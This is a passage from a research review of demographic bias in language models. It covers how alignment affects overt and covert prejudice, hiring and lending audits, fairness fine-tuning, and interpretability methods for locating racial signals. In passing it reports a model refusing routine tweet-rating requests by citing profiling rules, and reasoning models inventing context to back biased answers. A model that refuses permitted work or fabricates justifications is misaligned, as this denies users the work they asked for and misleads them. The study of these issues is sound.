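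The overt stereotypes improved significantly, but the covert ones did not change significantly. The paper's claim that human feedback can make the discrepancy worse means that the gap between the two widened because the overt stereotypes improved.

This comparison uses only one pair of OpenAI models, and they differ in more than human feedback. Hofmann and colleagues also compared only the models' adjectives, not their job or trial decisions, so they didn't show directly that human feedback leaves decisions unchanged.

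Larger models also showed less overt prejudice and more covert prejudice than smaller ones. *Explicit vs. Implicit* (2025) reports the same divergence with larger models and more training data. According to Weeber and colleagues, that study also found that additional preference optimisation reduced explicit but not implicit bias.

Hofmann and colleagues think developers are part of the cause. Most people recognise overt racism, so developers filter it out of the training text, penalise it in feedback and test for it before release. Fewer people know about dialect prejudice, and at the time no standard step in training or testing dealt with it.

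### When "black" and "white" are colours

A stronger design compares a base model with the aligned version built from it, since both share the same pre-training. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) did this in *Aligned but Blind*, using Llama 3 70B and 9,232 prompts. Their explicit prompts asked how much the model agreed with statements such as "black is related to revolver and white is related to wallet". Their implicit prompts asked the model to pair the words itself. An unbiased model should reject the statements, scoring near 0%, and pair "black" with the negative words about half the time.

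| Prompt | Base | Aligned |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit, "black" and "white" | 49.6% | 8.1% |
| Implicit, "black" and "white" | 64.1% | 91.4% |

Alignment therefore removed most of the explicit bias but made the implicit pairings much more one-sided. The implicit score depended on the wording of the prompts. The aligned model scored only 38.5% when they used names such as DeShawn and Jake. It scored 93.6% when a prefix made clear that the words meant colours, almost the same as with plain "black" and "white".

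Sun and colleagues suspected that the aligned model was reading "black" and "white" as colours, and tested this in the smaller Llama 3 8B models with activation patching. They ran an implicit prompt and saved the activations at the two words. They then ran a new prompt, which asked whether a masked word referred to race or color, and replaced the activations at the masked word with the saved ones. Their score is the average rise in the probability of "color" minus the average rise in the probability of "race", so a positive score means the model treats the word more as a colour.

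| Source of the saved activations | Base | Aligned |
|---|---|---|
| "Black" and "white", meaning unclear | −0.022 | 0.188 |
| "Black" and "white", clearly colours | −0.022 | 0.189 |
| Names that signal race | −0.038 | −0.345 |

In the aligned model, the ambiguous words behaved almost exactly like colour words, and their effects rose and fell together across layers, with a correlation of 0.94. The base model retained both meanings. Sun and colleagues conclude that the aligned model has safeguards against racial bias, but that these are not activated when it doesn't represent race. They support this by showing that the bias fell when they made the model represent race more strongly, an intervention that belongs with the steering methods discussed later.

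The same evidence supports the objection that the task may not measure attitudes to a racial group. If the aligned model reads "black" as a colour, pairing it with "guilty" or "unpleasant" may reflect what English speakers associate with the colour. Sun and colleagues reply that a pairing counts as bias if a reader could plausibly take it as racial. That standard is sensible for text that people will read, but it matters less to a lender, whose files contain names rather than the bare word "black". With names, the aligned model did not show the bias. It scored 38.5%, below the neutral 50%, although any response that didn't pair the Black name with the negative words would lower the score, including a failure to answer.

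The patching results also come from the 8B model, while the headline figures come from the 70B model. The aligned 8B model still gave biased answers to 61.1% of the explicit prompts, so it had not learned to avoid overt bias as the 70B model had. The study is good evidence that alignment can change how a model interprets an ambiguous word, but poor evidence that alignment increases bias in decisions about named people.

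### Hiring decisions before and after post-training

Wang and colleagues ran the largest comparison based on model decisions, testing 29 models (20 instruction-tuned and 9 pre-trained) on 177 occupations. Each model made 70,800 choices between two résumés that differed in qualifications and in a statement of the candidate's gender, race and disability status. A regression separated the effect of each attribute from that of education, experience, grades and skills. The coefficients are log ratios, so a coefficient of 0.126 means the model chooses a candidate from that group 13% more often than an equally qualified opponent (e^0.126 ≈ 1.13).

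The table shows results for the ten pairs of models that had the same architecture before and after post-training. The last column is the sum of the other two, calculated before rounding.

| Candidate attribute | Base models | Change after post-training | Post-trained models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female | +0.026 | +0.101 | +0.126 |
| Black | +0.019 | +0.077 | +0.096 |
| Disabled | −0.035 | −0.053 | −0.087 |
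| One more year of education | +0.021 | +0.075 | +0.097 |
| One more year of experience | +0.094 | +0.306 | +0.399 |

Post-training enlarged the advantages for female and Black candidates about fivefold and the penalty for disabled candidates about two and a half times. The base models' coefficient implies a gap of 1.3 percentage points in favour of a woman over an equally qualified man, and the post-trained models' coefficient implies a gap of 6.3 points. In the post-trained models, having no work experience roughly doubled the disability penalty and reduced the female advantage by almost half.

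The last two rows of the table complicate the claim that alignment amplifies bias. The base models barely responded to qualifications either, and in the full sample, qualifications and demographics together explained almost none of their choices. A model that chooses nearly at random will have small coefficients for everything, and training it to do the task will increase them all.

Dividing each demographic coefficient by the coefficient for a year of education removes most of this effect. By this measure, post-training hardly changed the advantage for women, which went from about 1.2 to 1.3 years of education, or the advantage for Black candidates, which went from about 0.9 to 1.0 years. It reduced the penalty for disabled candidates from about 1.6 years to 0.9. These ratios are rough because the coefficients before post-training are small, but the disability penalty also shrinks when divided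 by the coefficient for a year of experience.

*How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) also finds base models unresponsive to what is in the prompt. It studied cues that push a model towards a particular answer, such as a suggestion in the prompt. On questions the model could answer correctly, these cues changed 5.3% of answers before supervised fine-tuning and 57.7% after. Most base models almost never followed the cues, though Qwen's did so more often. As models learn to use a prompt, they also seem to become more sensitive to parts of it that should not matter.

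Both measures are valid. Rejected applicants face the absolute gap, which is larger after post-training. However, no employer would screen résumés with a base model that ignores experience, so the fivefold increase doesn't show that a usable model would have been fairer with less alignment. The post-trained models also don't compare badly with human employers on disability. In the field experiments that Wang and colleagues use as a benchmark, employers gave disabled applicants 41% fewer positive responses.

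These résumés name the group, so they provide little evidence about covert bias. Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, ran a similar comparison with indirect cues. They had the base and post-trained versions of ten models from different developers choose between two applicants across 76 occupations. Names signalled race and gender, and graduation year signalled age.

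On average, post-training shifted callbacks by 1.5 percentage points towards Black-associated names and 1.1 points towards female ones. A few models account for most of these shifts. The base versions of Gemma 3 and Granite 4 penalised Black-associated names by 7.1 and 6.5 points, and post-training brought those gaps to −0.2 and +1.0. Without these two models, the average shift on race is close to zero. Without Nemotron Nano 3, whose preference for female names rose from 3.3 to 9.8 points, the average shift on gender falls to 0.5 points.

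Post-training did, however, lower callbacks for applicants over 40, by 3.6 points on average and in eight of the ten models. Granite 4 went from no age gap to a 10-point penalty for applicants over 40. Qualifications came to matter more on average. How well an applicant's job title, degree and skills matched the vacancy explained 9.3% of the variation in callbacks before post-training and 16.5% after.

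Output-level training had mixed effects. It nearly eliminated a covert racial gap in two models, left that gap almost unchanged in most of the others, and introduced or enlarged a covert age gap in most of them. Outsiders can't run the same comparison on Claude or GPT because their developers don't release the base versions. The small name gaps that recent audits found in those models using simple prompts could therefore come from safety training, other parts of training, or the prompts.

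### What the safety data covers

Wang and colleagues looked for the source of the disability penalty in the fine-tuning data of Olmo 3, the only family in their study whose training data is fully public. They had a language model classify the 110,295 conversations labelled as safety data and checked samples by hand. Disability appeared in 4.6% of conversations, race in 5.1% and gender in 5.8%. The difference was larger in conversations about how people in a group are or should be treated, where disability appeared 22% less often than gender and 33% less often than race. In conversations that argued for a group's equal standing, disability appeared 34% less often than gender and 40% less often than race.

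The pattern fits the idea that a model learns to favour the groups defended in its safety data. But it is a correlation across only three groups, and the difference in coverage is modest for an effect that changes sign. Nobody has yet added disability examples to the data and retrained the model, which would be the direct test. The analysis covers only the sample conversations used for fine-tuning, not the preference pairs used afterwards.

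Results on age give this explanation some further support. The tuned models that Weeber and colleagues tested had BBQ bias scores between 17 and 38 on ambiguous questions about age, but no higher than 6 on those about race. Bone and colleagues also found the most consistent harm on age. Neither group counted how often age appears in safety data, so the explanation remains a guess.

Olmo's developers publish a version of the model after each stage of post-training, which makes the effect of each stage easier to see. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) tracked a preference for harmless options through these versions. In Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct, the preference stayed flat through supervised fine-tuning and jumped at DPO. The Think version went through the same stages and never acquired it. The preference pairs for Instruct rank chat replies, while those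 for Think contrast the work of a stronger and a weaker reasoner. DPO's effect therefore seems to depend on what the pairs compare.

Hiring decisions changed at a different stage. Bone and colleagues ran their test on the same series of Olmo versions, and the table gives the callback gaps in percentage points.

| Group | Base | After fine-tuning | After DPO | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black-associated names | +2.0 | −0.4 | −0.2 | −0.1 |
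| Female-associated names | +2.6 | +2.6 | +2.3 | +2.4 |
| Over 40 | −5.1 | −10.1 | −9.4 | −9.3 |

Supervised fine-tuning removed the small advantage for Black-associated names and doubled the age penalty. DPO, the stage that trained the model to prefer harmless options, then moved every gap by less than a point. Such small changes are to be expected if the preference pairs rank chat replies and seldom involve choosing between candidates. However, these results come from one model family, and a developer who included such choices in the pairs could get a different result.

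### Reasoning before the answer

The evidence so far mostly concerns models that answer without reasoning first. Many current models do reason first, which may let them apply what they learned in safety training to cases that don't look sensitive. Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, tested this on fifteen stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health. In one task, the model had to assign a man's or a woman's name to each word in a list that mixed career and family words. A score of 1 means every choice followed the stereotype, 0 means there was no preference, and −1 means every choice went against it.

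| Models | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.589 | 0.181 |
| GPT-4.1 and o3 | 0.413 | 0.130 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.519 | 0.491 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.462 | 0.461 |

The differences for Gemini and Llama were not significant. The Claude result is the most convincing because the researchers switched reasoning on and off in the same model. For OpenAI, they had to compare two models, o3 with reasoning and GPT-4.1 without, so other differences between the models could explain the drop.

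Apsel and Jones then repeated the test with words unrelated to social groups. "Cause" and "restore" are neutral in themselves, but "cause" tends to appear near bad things and "restore" near good ones. The models reproduced these associations and reasoning did not reduce them, so reasoning doesn't weaken learned associations in general. A plausible explanation is that reasoning lets a model recognise a stereotype and apply the values it learned in post-training. The effect of reasoning on stereotypes was largest for the one linking race with guilt and absent for skin tone, where words such as "dark" and "light" have common non-racial meanings. This fits Sun and colleagues' finding that aligned models do better when race is unmistakable.

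If this explanation is right, safety training can reduce some covert bias, provided that the model reasons and its reasoning identifies what is at stake. However, word associations are different from decisions, and a model's result on one kind of test doesn't predict its result on the other. In Karvonen and Marks's hiring tests, Gemini's race gap almost vanished when the model reasoned first, but returned when the prompt asked for only the top 10% of candidates. Yet Gemini was one of the models whose word associations hardly changed.

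*Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning* (2026) found that asking models to reason step by step had a superficial and unreliable effect on gender bias. For a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and QwQ, a model trained to reason, reasoning improved neither the benchmark results nor the way the models' activations encoded gender bias. Some models invented context that wasn't in the question and based a biased answer on it. The paper concludes that real mitigation has to target the representations behind the behaviour. Its results show that reasoning often fails, but a separate test on decisions is needed to find out whether changing the representations works better.

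## Training on matched decisions instead of refusals

Refusal training works on a model's outputs, and its target is a polite reply to an offensive request. A developer can also train outputs toward a different target, so that the model gives both sides of a matched pair the same decision. If that reduces covert bias where refusal training does not, then refusal training fails because of its target, not because it works on outputs.

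### Two forms of the objective

This target is based on counterfactual fairness. In 2017, Kusner and colleagues defined a model as fair to a person if its output would have been the same had that person belonged to another group (as recounted in Demir, Shen and colleagues, 2026, *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*). Two years later, Garg and colleagues applied the idea to text. They swapped the word that named a group in a comment and penalised a toxicity classifier for scoring the two versions differently.

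One form of the objective adds such a penalty to the ordinary training loss:

L = L_task + λ × | s(x) − s(x′) |

Here s(x) is the model's score for one version of a file, s(x′) is its score for the other, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The task loss is needed because a model that approves everyone has no difference to penalise. Qureshi, Es-Sebbani and colleagues (2024) found a similar problem in *REFINE-LM*. They asked models which of two people, such as John and Mary, was a senator, and set the reward to minus the size of the model's bias towards either. They note that answers with zero probability also earn the maximum reward.

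The other form fixes a target t, usually the score the model originally gave to one of the versions, and trains the model to give that score to both:

L = −log p(t | x) − log p(t | x′)

Suppose the target is 4 out of 5, and the model gives that score a probability of 0.5 for the first version and 0.1 for the second. The two loss terms are 0.69 and 2.30, so most of the loss comes from the second version. Supervised fine-tuning can use this loss directly, with the target as the sample answer to both prompts. With DPO, the developer would mark the same decision as the better answer for both versions, which adds a comparison between versions that an ordinary preference pair lacks.

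### Fine-tuning on pairs of tweets

To reduce dialect bias in LLaMA-3.1-8B, Kondapally and colleagues first had the model rate each Standard American English tweet on its own for the twelve traits. They then used those ratings as a fixed target, fine-tuning the model to give them to both the tweet and its African American English counterpart. They trained on 80% of the pairs, which left at most about 200 for the final test. They report results for LoRA, which takes less compute than full-model fine-tuning because it freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to some layers. The paper also mentions full-model fine-tuning but reports no separate results for it.

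When the fine-tuned model rated texts one at a time, the effect of dialect shrank on about half of the traits, but the paper is inconsistent about which ones. Its results section lists laziness, unsophistication and incoherence as improved, and intelligence, articulation and sophistication among those that got worse. Its introduction lists the last three as improved. A mix-up over signs could explain this, because bias against African American English gives a positive Cohen's d for articulation but a negative one for incoherence. Unsophistication and incoherence are the safest to count as improvements, since the overview figure lists them too.

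The improvement did not carry over to side-by-side ratings, where dialect bias tends to be larger. In that format, the bias shrank on determination, sophistication, rudeness and aggression but grew on the other eight traits, including unsophistication and incoherence. The paper also concludes that differences within individual pairs persisted even where the average improved.

The targets were noisy. When the researchers ran each prompt five times, LLaMA-3.1-8B gave consistent ratings for only 5% to 27% of prompts, depending on the trait and dialect. They took the majority rating, but with answers this unstable, it is still a rough estimate of how the model rates a tweet.

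Fine-tuning greatly reduced refusals. Before it, the model refused to rate 42% of the African American English tweets and 39% of the standard ones, usually citing rules against profiling or judging people. Afterwards it refused 5.46% and 2.85%. Every training example had a rating as its answer, so the model probably learned to answer such requests with one. The gap between the dialects only narrowed from 3 points to 2.6, and the model now refused African American English tweets nearly twice as often as standard ones. The drop in refusals also makes the bias results harder to interpret, because they exclude refusals and the fine-tuned model rated many tweets that the original had declined.

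A developer can also try stating the objective in the prompt instead of training the model on it. Kondapally and colleagues told the model not to let dialect influence its ratings. This sometimes worked better than fine-tuning, but the results varied more from run to run. In hiring, *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) tested four models on 4,100 anonymised résumés with subtle sociocultural markers. The original prompt included an instruction to use the full range of scores, and the average disparity between groups was 0.067. Deleting that instruction lowered the disparity to 0.064, and replacing it with an instruction to give identical candidates identical scores lowered it to 0.061.

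### Supervised examples or preferences

*Compositional Bias Control in Large Language Models* (Mahesh, 2025) compared supervised fine-tuning with DPO on a writing task. LLaMA-3.1-8B Instruct had to complete "The [occupation] was" in 8 to 15 words, including at least one word for assertiveness, such as "decisive", and one for warmth, such as "caring". The prompt didn't ask for these two kinds of word, so the model could learn to include them only from training. Supervised fine-tuning used 750 sample sentences, while DPO used 750 pairs in which the better sentence had both kinds of word and the worse one did not.

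After supervised fine-tuning, 99.87% of the sentences met the requirement. After DPO, about 4.5% did, and 66% contained neither kind of word. Mahesh attributes this to the method, because the model learns from a preference that one sentence is better than another, but not that a sentence must have both properties.

The DPO loss allows such a failure because training can lower the loss by making the worse sentence rare, even if the model then writes a third kind of sentence that appears in no pair. But the experiment doesn't show that preference learning can't teach a two-part requirement. The supervised examples came from 18 templates filled with the same twenty words that the test counted, so the model could score well by copying the pattern. Mahesh also used a learning rate four times higher for supervised fine-tuning than for DPO.

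The task in Mahesh's experiment has little bearing on decisions about people. A model that describes nurses as both decisive and caring may still reject a nurse because of her name, and the experiment had no matched pairs that could reveal this. The failure is also less likely with decisions. If a lender reads only the scores for "approve" and "deny", a third answer cannot affect the decision, which depends on the ratio that DPO changes. Anyone using DPO should check what the model produces after training, but Mahesh's result is no reason to rule it out for screening.

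### How close the research comes to hiring and lending

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have used DPO or supervised fine-tuning on matched hiring, lending or admissions decisions. The closest is *Mitigating LLM biases toward spurious social contexts using direct preference optimization* (Nam and Demszky, 2026). It used DPO on models that rate teachers from classroom transcripts, so that irrelevant social information would not affect the ratings. The preferred answer was the model's own reasoning on a version of the prompt without that information.

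Most other studies train models to use less biased wording. Allam (2024), in *BiasDPO*, taught Microsoft's Phi-2 to prefer less biased text, and *BiasGRPO* (2026) uses reinforcement learning for the same purpose. Korkmaz, Nair and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation Models at Work*, tested their method on a real hiring platform, but trained the model to correct biased language in job descriptions, not to assess applicants.

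Demir and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on matched prompts and then measured its decisions. They built 2,582 pairs of requests that differed only in "black" or "white", or in "female" or "male", and trained on the 1,737 pairs where the difference should not matter. They used GRPO, an algorithm that samples 16 answers to a prompt, scores them with a reward model and makes the above-average ones more likely. It does not compare answers between the two prompts in a pair.

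Ordinary GRPO made the model more helpful and more biased. On DiscrimEval, a set of yes-or-no decisions such as whether to approve a loan, it had the largest gap of the five methods tested. One cause was the reward model, which gave higher scores to answers written for the group named in the prompt, so the model learned to tailor its answers to that group. The reward model also scored the same answer higher under the white version of a prompt in 69.0% of comparisons and under the male version in 73.8%, but a constant difference of this kind cancels out when GRPO compares answers to a single prompt.

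Adding a term that compared the two sides slowed the growth of the decision gap but did not stop it. In a second experiment that mixed in prompts where group differences do matter, the gap ended as large as under ordinary GRPO. The starting model had almost no gap but was unhelpful, so some of the increase may come from the model learning to use the prompt at all, as with the base models that ignored qualifications.

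These results are only indirect evidence about covert bias. The published gaps come from prompts that state race and gender outright, and the model was trained on requests for advice and information, not on decisions.

Both experiments still suggest that the choice of training target affects bias. Kondapally and colleagues reduced some dialect effects by training on outputs, and Demir and colleagues slowed the growth of a bias that ordinary reward training enlarged. Neither experiment closed a decision gap, so they don't show that output-level training is sufficient.

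Comparing refusal training directly with an edit to a model's activations changes both the level of the intervention (outputs or activations) and its target (refusal or equal treatment), so a better result for the edit could come from either. Developers can pursue equal treatment at both levels. Demir and colleagues cite earlier work that trained a model to reproduce either its response to a prompt without the biasing information or its activations on that prompt. The fair comparison for a representation-level method is therefore output-level training on matched decisions.

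### Which side supplies the target

A developer who trains a model to make the same decision for both groups still has to choose what that decision should be. To close the 12.6-point gap that Karvonen and Marks measured in Gemma-3-12B, a developer could copy the model's decisions for white-associated names, which would put both groups' acceptance rate at 43.2%, or its decisions for Black-associated names, which would put it at 55.9%. An employer with a fixed number of interviews could also average each résumé's scores under the two names and interview the candidates with the highest averages.

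Kondapally and colleagues used the ratings of the standard tweets because the model judged those less negatively. They acknowledge that this makes one dialect the reference point for the other. With résumés, which group is treated better depends on the model and the attribute. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) audited 14 models on matched résumés for real job postings. An older model favoured white applicants, while models from 2024 onwards showed no gap or favoured Black applicants. Wang and colleagues found advantages for Black and female candidates and a penalty for disabled ones. A developer who always copied the decision for a white man without a disability would remove both the advantages and the penalty.

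A third option is to use the model's decision on a neutral version, such as a résumé with the name removed, as the target. Demir and colleagues point out that this assumes a neutral version exists and that the model behaves well on it. The first assumption fails for dialect, because every cover letter is written in some dialect.

### How many cues to cover

Training a model on pairs that differ only in names does not directly teach it to ignore a college or a dialect. The disparities in *Small Changes, Big Impact* arose in already anonymised résumés. Demir and colleagues' word-swapping rules have a similar limit, since they exchange words such as "she" and "he" but do not change names or other indirect cues.

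Training a model to reduce bias on one attribute can change its bias on others. *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026) used DPO to reduce gender bias in three models with seven or eight billion parameters and tested them on nine attributes in BBQ. The overall results improved, but bias on some of the untargeted attributes got worse. BBQ names the groups, so the same may not happen with covert cues. Even so, a developer who trains on race should at least measure bias on gender, age and disability.

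Covering every demographic attribute at once is expensive, because four racial groups, two genders and two age bands already require 16 versions of each file. Some differences in treatment should also remain. Demir and colleagues judged that 379 of their pairs needed different answers, for example because a health risk differs between the sexes. On questions where different treatment was warranted, their strongest method gave fewer correct answers than ordinary GRPO after the mixed training.

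An alternative is to correct the reward model, which influences every later answer. *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (2026) trains the reward model under a fairness constraint, which can be counterfactual fairness, and extends the method to DPO and GRPO. This would address the kind of preference Demir and colleagues found, but equal rewards for text do not guarantee equal decisions on applicants.

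### Learning only the trained format

Models trained this way typically fail by treating the two sides equally only in the format they were trained on. Kondapally and colleagues trained on single ratings, and most effects in side-by-side comparisons grew. Demir and colleagues penalised differences between the model's next-token probabilities under the two prompts. The model did well on multiple-choice and yes-or-no tests but poorly in open text. When asked how to reach a long-term savings goal, it gave a white user general advice on budgeting and investing but referred a Black user to Black-led financial institutions and churches.

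The likely reason is that the loss covers only the prompts in the training set. The model can reduce this loss while still representing dialect or race, and it can use that information on other prompts. Poorly chosen prompts can also leave the model almost nothing to learn. On Karvonen and Marks's simple hiring prompts, for example, a penalty on the difference would have been close to zero, and training only on them would have left out the prompts with company descriptions that produced the gaps.

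A developer should therefore build the training pairs from the prompts that the employer or lender will use, including the company text and selection rule, and vary the format. At least one format, such as ranking several candidates, should be left out of training. If the gap closes in the formats used in training but not in that one, the model has not learned to ignore the cue.

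## Finding the demographic signal and testing whether decisions use it

Training on matched decisions can narrow a gap on the prompts it covers while the model still represents race, gender or dialect internally. Representation-level methods work on that internal representation, so an engineer has to find it and then test whether it affects decisions.

Three claims about a demographic signal are easy to confuse. The signal is readable if a classifier can recover a person's group from the model's activations. It can affect decisions if altering it by some amount, however large, changes the model's answers. It does affect decisions if the model relies on it when processing ordinary files, and only then are applicants treated differently. For example, a model that drafts letters to applicants has to keep track of their names, so race may be readable from its activations even if names never affect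 who gets accepted.

### Difference of group means

The simplest method is to subtract one group's average activation from the other's. This needs no training, only examples labelled by group, ideally in matched pairs. But it gives a different vector at every layer, and *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* notes that finding the best layer takes an exhaustive search. The paper also describes a variant that needs no labels. For gender, it subtracts the average activation for neutral texts from each text's activation, then weights the result by how much more probability the model assigns to one gender than the other.

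An average difference can hide disagreement between pairs. Suppose each activation has two numbers. If the differences for two pairs are both (2, 0), the average is (2, 0) and both pairs point in exactly that direction. If the differences are (2, 3) and (2, −3), the average is still (2, 0), but neither pair points in that direction. The cosine similarity between each pair and the average, which is 1 for vectors with the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones, is then only 0.55. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) found that this similarity predicts how reliably adding the vector changes a model's behaviour. Calculating it requires only the pairs used to compute the average.

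### Linear probes

The logistic function σ turns a linear probe's weighted sum into a probability:

P(group A | h) = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the activation, w is the list of weights and b is a constant. Unlike a difference of means, a probe accounts for variation within each group. Suppose the group averages differ by 1 on two of the activation's numbers, but within each group the first number has a variance of 1 and the second a variance of 100. The difference of means weights both equally. If the two numbers vary independently, the best probe gives the second a hundredth of the first's weight, because most of the second number's variation is unrelated to the group.

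Researchers often report a probe's performance as its AUC, the probability that a random text from group A scores higher than a random text from group B. An AUC of 0.5 means chance performance, and 1 means perfect separation. A high AUC on new texts shows that the probe can detect the attribute, but a low one is harder to interpret.

*When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (Hai and Li, 2026) tested probes for gender, race, religion and age on six models: four sizes of GPT-2, BERT-base and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. When every text contained an explicit marker, such as "Black person" or "White person", the probes' AUC was 1.000 for all 24 combinations of model and attribute. When only 30% of 300 texts contained a marker, the AUC fell to between 0.67 and 0.73. Both tests used the same models, so the drop came from the texts.

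Their theory explains the drop by drawing one text at random from each group. If a fraction a of texts carry a marker, both texts have one with probability a², exactly one does with probability 2a(1 − a), and neither does with probability (1 − a)². In the last case the probe can only guess. The highest possible AUC is therefore

a² × Φ(s/√2) + 2a(1 − a) × Φ(s/(2√2)) + (1 − a)²/2

where s is the distance between the two groups' marked texts relative to the spread within each group, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. In the models tested, s was between 8 and 40, which makes both values of Φ almost exactly 1. The formula then simplifies to 1 − (1 − a)²/2, which is 0.755 when a is 0.3. The actual probes did slightly worse because they had to learn their weights from only 300 texts. More complex classifiers can't beat this limit if unmarked texts really contain no information about the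 group, and in practice they usually did worse than linear probes.

The theory also estimates how many test texts an auditor needs when the signal is weak:

n ≈ [ 2.05 × (z₁ + z₂) / (s × a) ]²

For a 5% false-positive rate z₁ is 1.645, and for an 80% chance of detecting a real signal z₂ is 0.842. If s is 1, the auditor needs about 290 texts when 30% of them carry a marker and about 2,600 when only 10% do. Pooling the results of cross-validation, as many studies do, roughly doubles the number of texts needed. Even when the model separates the groups very strongly, an audit of 300 texts needs markers in about 5% to 6% of them. Hai and Li recommend calling a null result below the detection limit "underpowered", because it can't show that the model is unbiased.

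Every file in a matched-pair audit contains a demographic cue, so a probe may score close to 1 whether a model represents the group strongly or only moderately. The score therefore can't show which models represent it more strongly.

Texts without a marker may also contain indirect cues. Hai and Li trained a gender probe on marked sentences, then applied it to sentences about 16 professions that mentioned neither men nor women. The probe separated male-dominated from female-dominated professions with an AUC between 0.69 and 0.87. A gender probe on résumés may therefore partly detect the candidate's occupation, and editing activations along its direction could change how the model represents both gender and occupation.

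### Distributed alignment search

Probes and group averages can find a signal without using the model's decisions. Distributed alignment search, introduced in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), looks for a subspace of an activation, which can include many directions, that produces a particular effect on the output. Nguyen and Tan used the method to look for representations of race in Gemma 2B and LLaMA 3.2 3B.

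One of their examples starts with Gustavo, who applies to the University of Michigan with a grade average of 3.69, seven clubs and three strong letters. The model rejects this application but accepts it under the name Mei. The researchers pair it with another application, this time from a Mei with a grade average of 1.73, two clubs and no letters. They run both through the model and, at one layer and token, replace part of Gustavo's activation with the same part of Mei's:

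h′ = (I − P) h_Gustavo + P h_Mei

P picks out the part of an activation inside the subspace, and I − P picks out the rest. If an activation had two numbers and the subspace contained only the first, replacing that part of (3, 5) with the same part of (1, 2) would give (1, 5). This swap is called an interchange intervention. The model then finishes its processing from h′.

The correct result is an acceptance, because the model accepts Gustavo's file when the name is changed to Mei. If the subspace also carried over Mei's weak grades, the model would probably reject the file. Training adjusts the subspace to make the correct decisions more likely over many such pairs, while the model's weights stay fixed. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of new pairs for which the swap gives the same decision as changing the name.

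Nguyen and Tan report accuracies of 74% to 85% for race at the best layer and token. Gemma reached 85% on admissions at layer 10 and 84% on hiring at layer 12, both at the last token of the prompt. For LLaMA, the paper gives the best accuracy as 72% in one place and 74% in another. In Gemma, accuracy on admissions was at chance in the earliest layer and only about 54% at layer 5, so the model's representation of race seems to form mostly between layers 5 and 10.

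The researchers compared swapping the learned subspace with two controls, swapping the whole activation and swapping a random subspace. For Gemma's admissions decisions, the learned subspace did best at all 20 universities. In hiring it usually did best, but a random subspace sometimes did better. For jobs where the model showed little bias, such as HR specialist, changing the name rarely changed the decision, so a swap that had no effect was usually correct.

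The method needs a lot of training data. Nguyen and Tan used 1,600 to 2,400 pairs per task and model, including many in which the name changed the decision, so they had to choose prompts on which the models were already biased. A model with almost no decision gap yields few pairs in which the name changes the decision.

The resulting subspaces were also large, using 500 of the activation's 2,048 dimensions in Gemma and 1,000 of 3,072 in LLaMA. A variant in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) learns the size during training, but Nguyen and Tan got better results by fixing it. A large subspace can hold information about more than race. The swap is also judged against changing the whole name, and half the names for each race were male and half female, so the subspace may include gender wherever gender affected the decision.

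The subspace also depended on the prompt's format. A subspace learned from applications written as sentences did no better than a random one in interchange tests when the same information appeared as a bulleted list. Averaging Gemma's subspace across races reduced the model's bias, as the next section describes, but a subspace found with one template may not work with another.

A successful swap can also be misleading. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes how a learned direction can combine two unrelated parts, one that varies between inputs but has no effect on the output, and another that could affect the output but normally stays constant. Swapping along the combined direction changes the second part and therefore the decision, although the model never uses that pathway on ordinary inputs.

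### Sparse autoencoder features

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network whose features add up to an approximation of the activation:

h ≈ W z + b

The vector z gives the strength of each feature's activation, and training keeps most of its values at zero. Each column of W is one feature's direction. Researchers can work out what a feature responds to by reading the texts that activate it most. This method requires an autoencoder for the model and layer being studied, so researchers often use published ones.

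Ahsan and Wallace used published autoencoders with about 16,000 features for the middle layers of two Gemma 2 models. To find a feature for Black identity, they took hospital discharge summaries from patients who reported their race as Black or white and recorded each feature's highest value in each summary. They trained a probe to predict race from these values, with a penalty that pushed most of its weights to zero. The feature with the largest weight responded to phrases such as "African American". Only 4.3% of the summaries mentioned race, but this feature alone distinguished the two groups with an AUC of 0.63 in the smaller model and 0.72 in the larger.

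The "Black" feature also responded to preterm labour and gestational hypertension, which are more common among Black patients. More worryingly, it responded to cocaine use, incarceration, gunshot wounds and altercations with the police. The researchers found similar associations in gpt-oss-20b, a larger model from another developer. A single direction from a probe doesn't come with a list of associations like these, so autoencoders are useful for finding out what a model associates with a group.

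Feature descriptions need checking, though. One feature was publicly labeled "references to vehicle maintenance and repairs", but in hospital notes it responded to heart valve replacements. Ahsan and Wallace had a language model write new descriptions from clinical text.

An autoencoder can also miss an attribute that other methods find. Tripathy and Buckmann searched four layers of Gemma-3-12B for features that differed between mortgage applications with Black-associated and white-associated names. The features they found had no recognisable connection to race, although a difference of means separated the two sets of applications. They suggest that race may be spread over many features, or that an autoencoder with 16,000 features is too small to isolate it.

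### A racial signal behind equal mortgage approvals

Tripathy and Buckmann's mortgage study shows that a model can treat two groups alike even when it contains a readable demographic signal that can change its decisions. Across the 1,500 matched pairs, Gemma-3-12B approved 27.27% of the applications with white-associated names and 27.13% of those with Black-associated names (p = 0.83). Its confidence, measured as the difference between its approval and denial scores, was also almost equal for the two groups.

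The researchers computed the difference-of-means vector at the last token of the prompt for every layer. Its length grew from about 0 in the first layer to about 1,200 in the penultimate one, then fell to about 8 in the last. They conclude that the model amplifies the racial signal and suppresses it just before answering.

The difference was about 1% of the size of a typical activation both at layer 24, where the growth began, and at layer 46, where it peaked. Much of the growth therefore seems to come from activations getting larger overall, not from race taking up a bigger share of them.

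To test whether the signal could move decisions, the researchers added or subtracted the difference μ, multiplied by a number k between 5 and 40:

h′ = h ± k × μ

They did this for 100 pairs, of which Gemma had approved 32 applications with white-associated names and 31 with Black-associated names.

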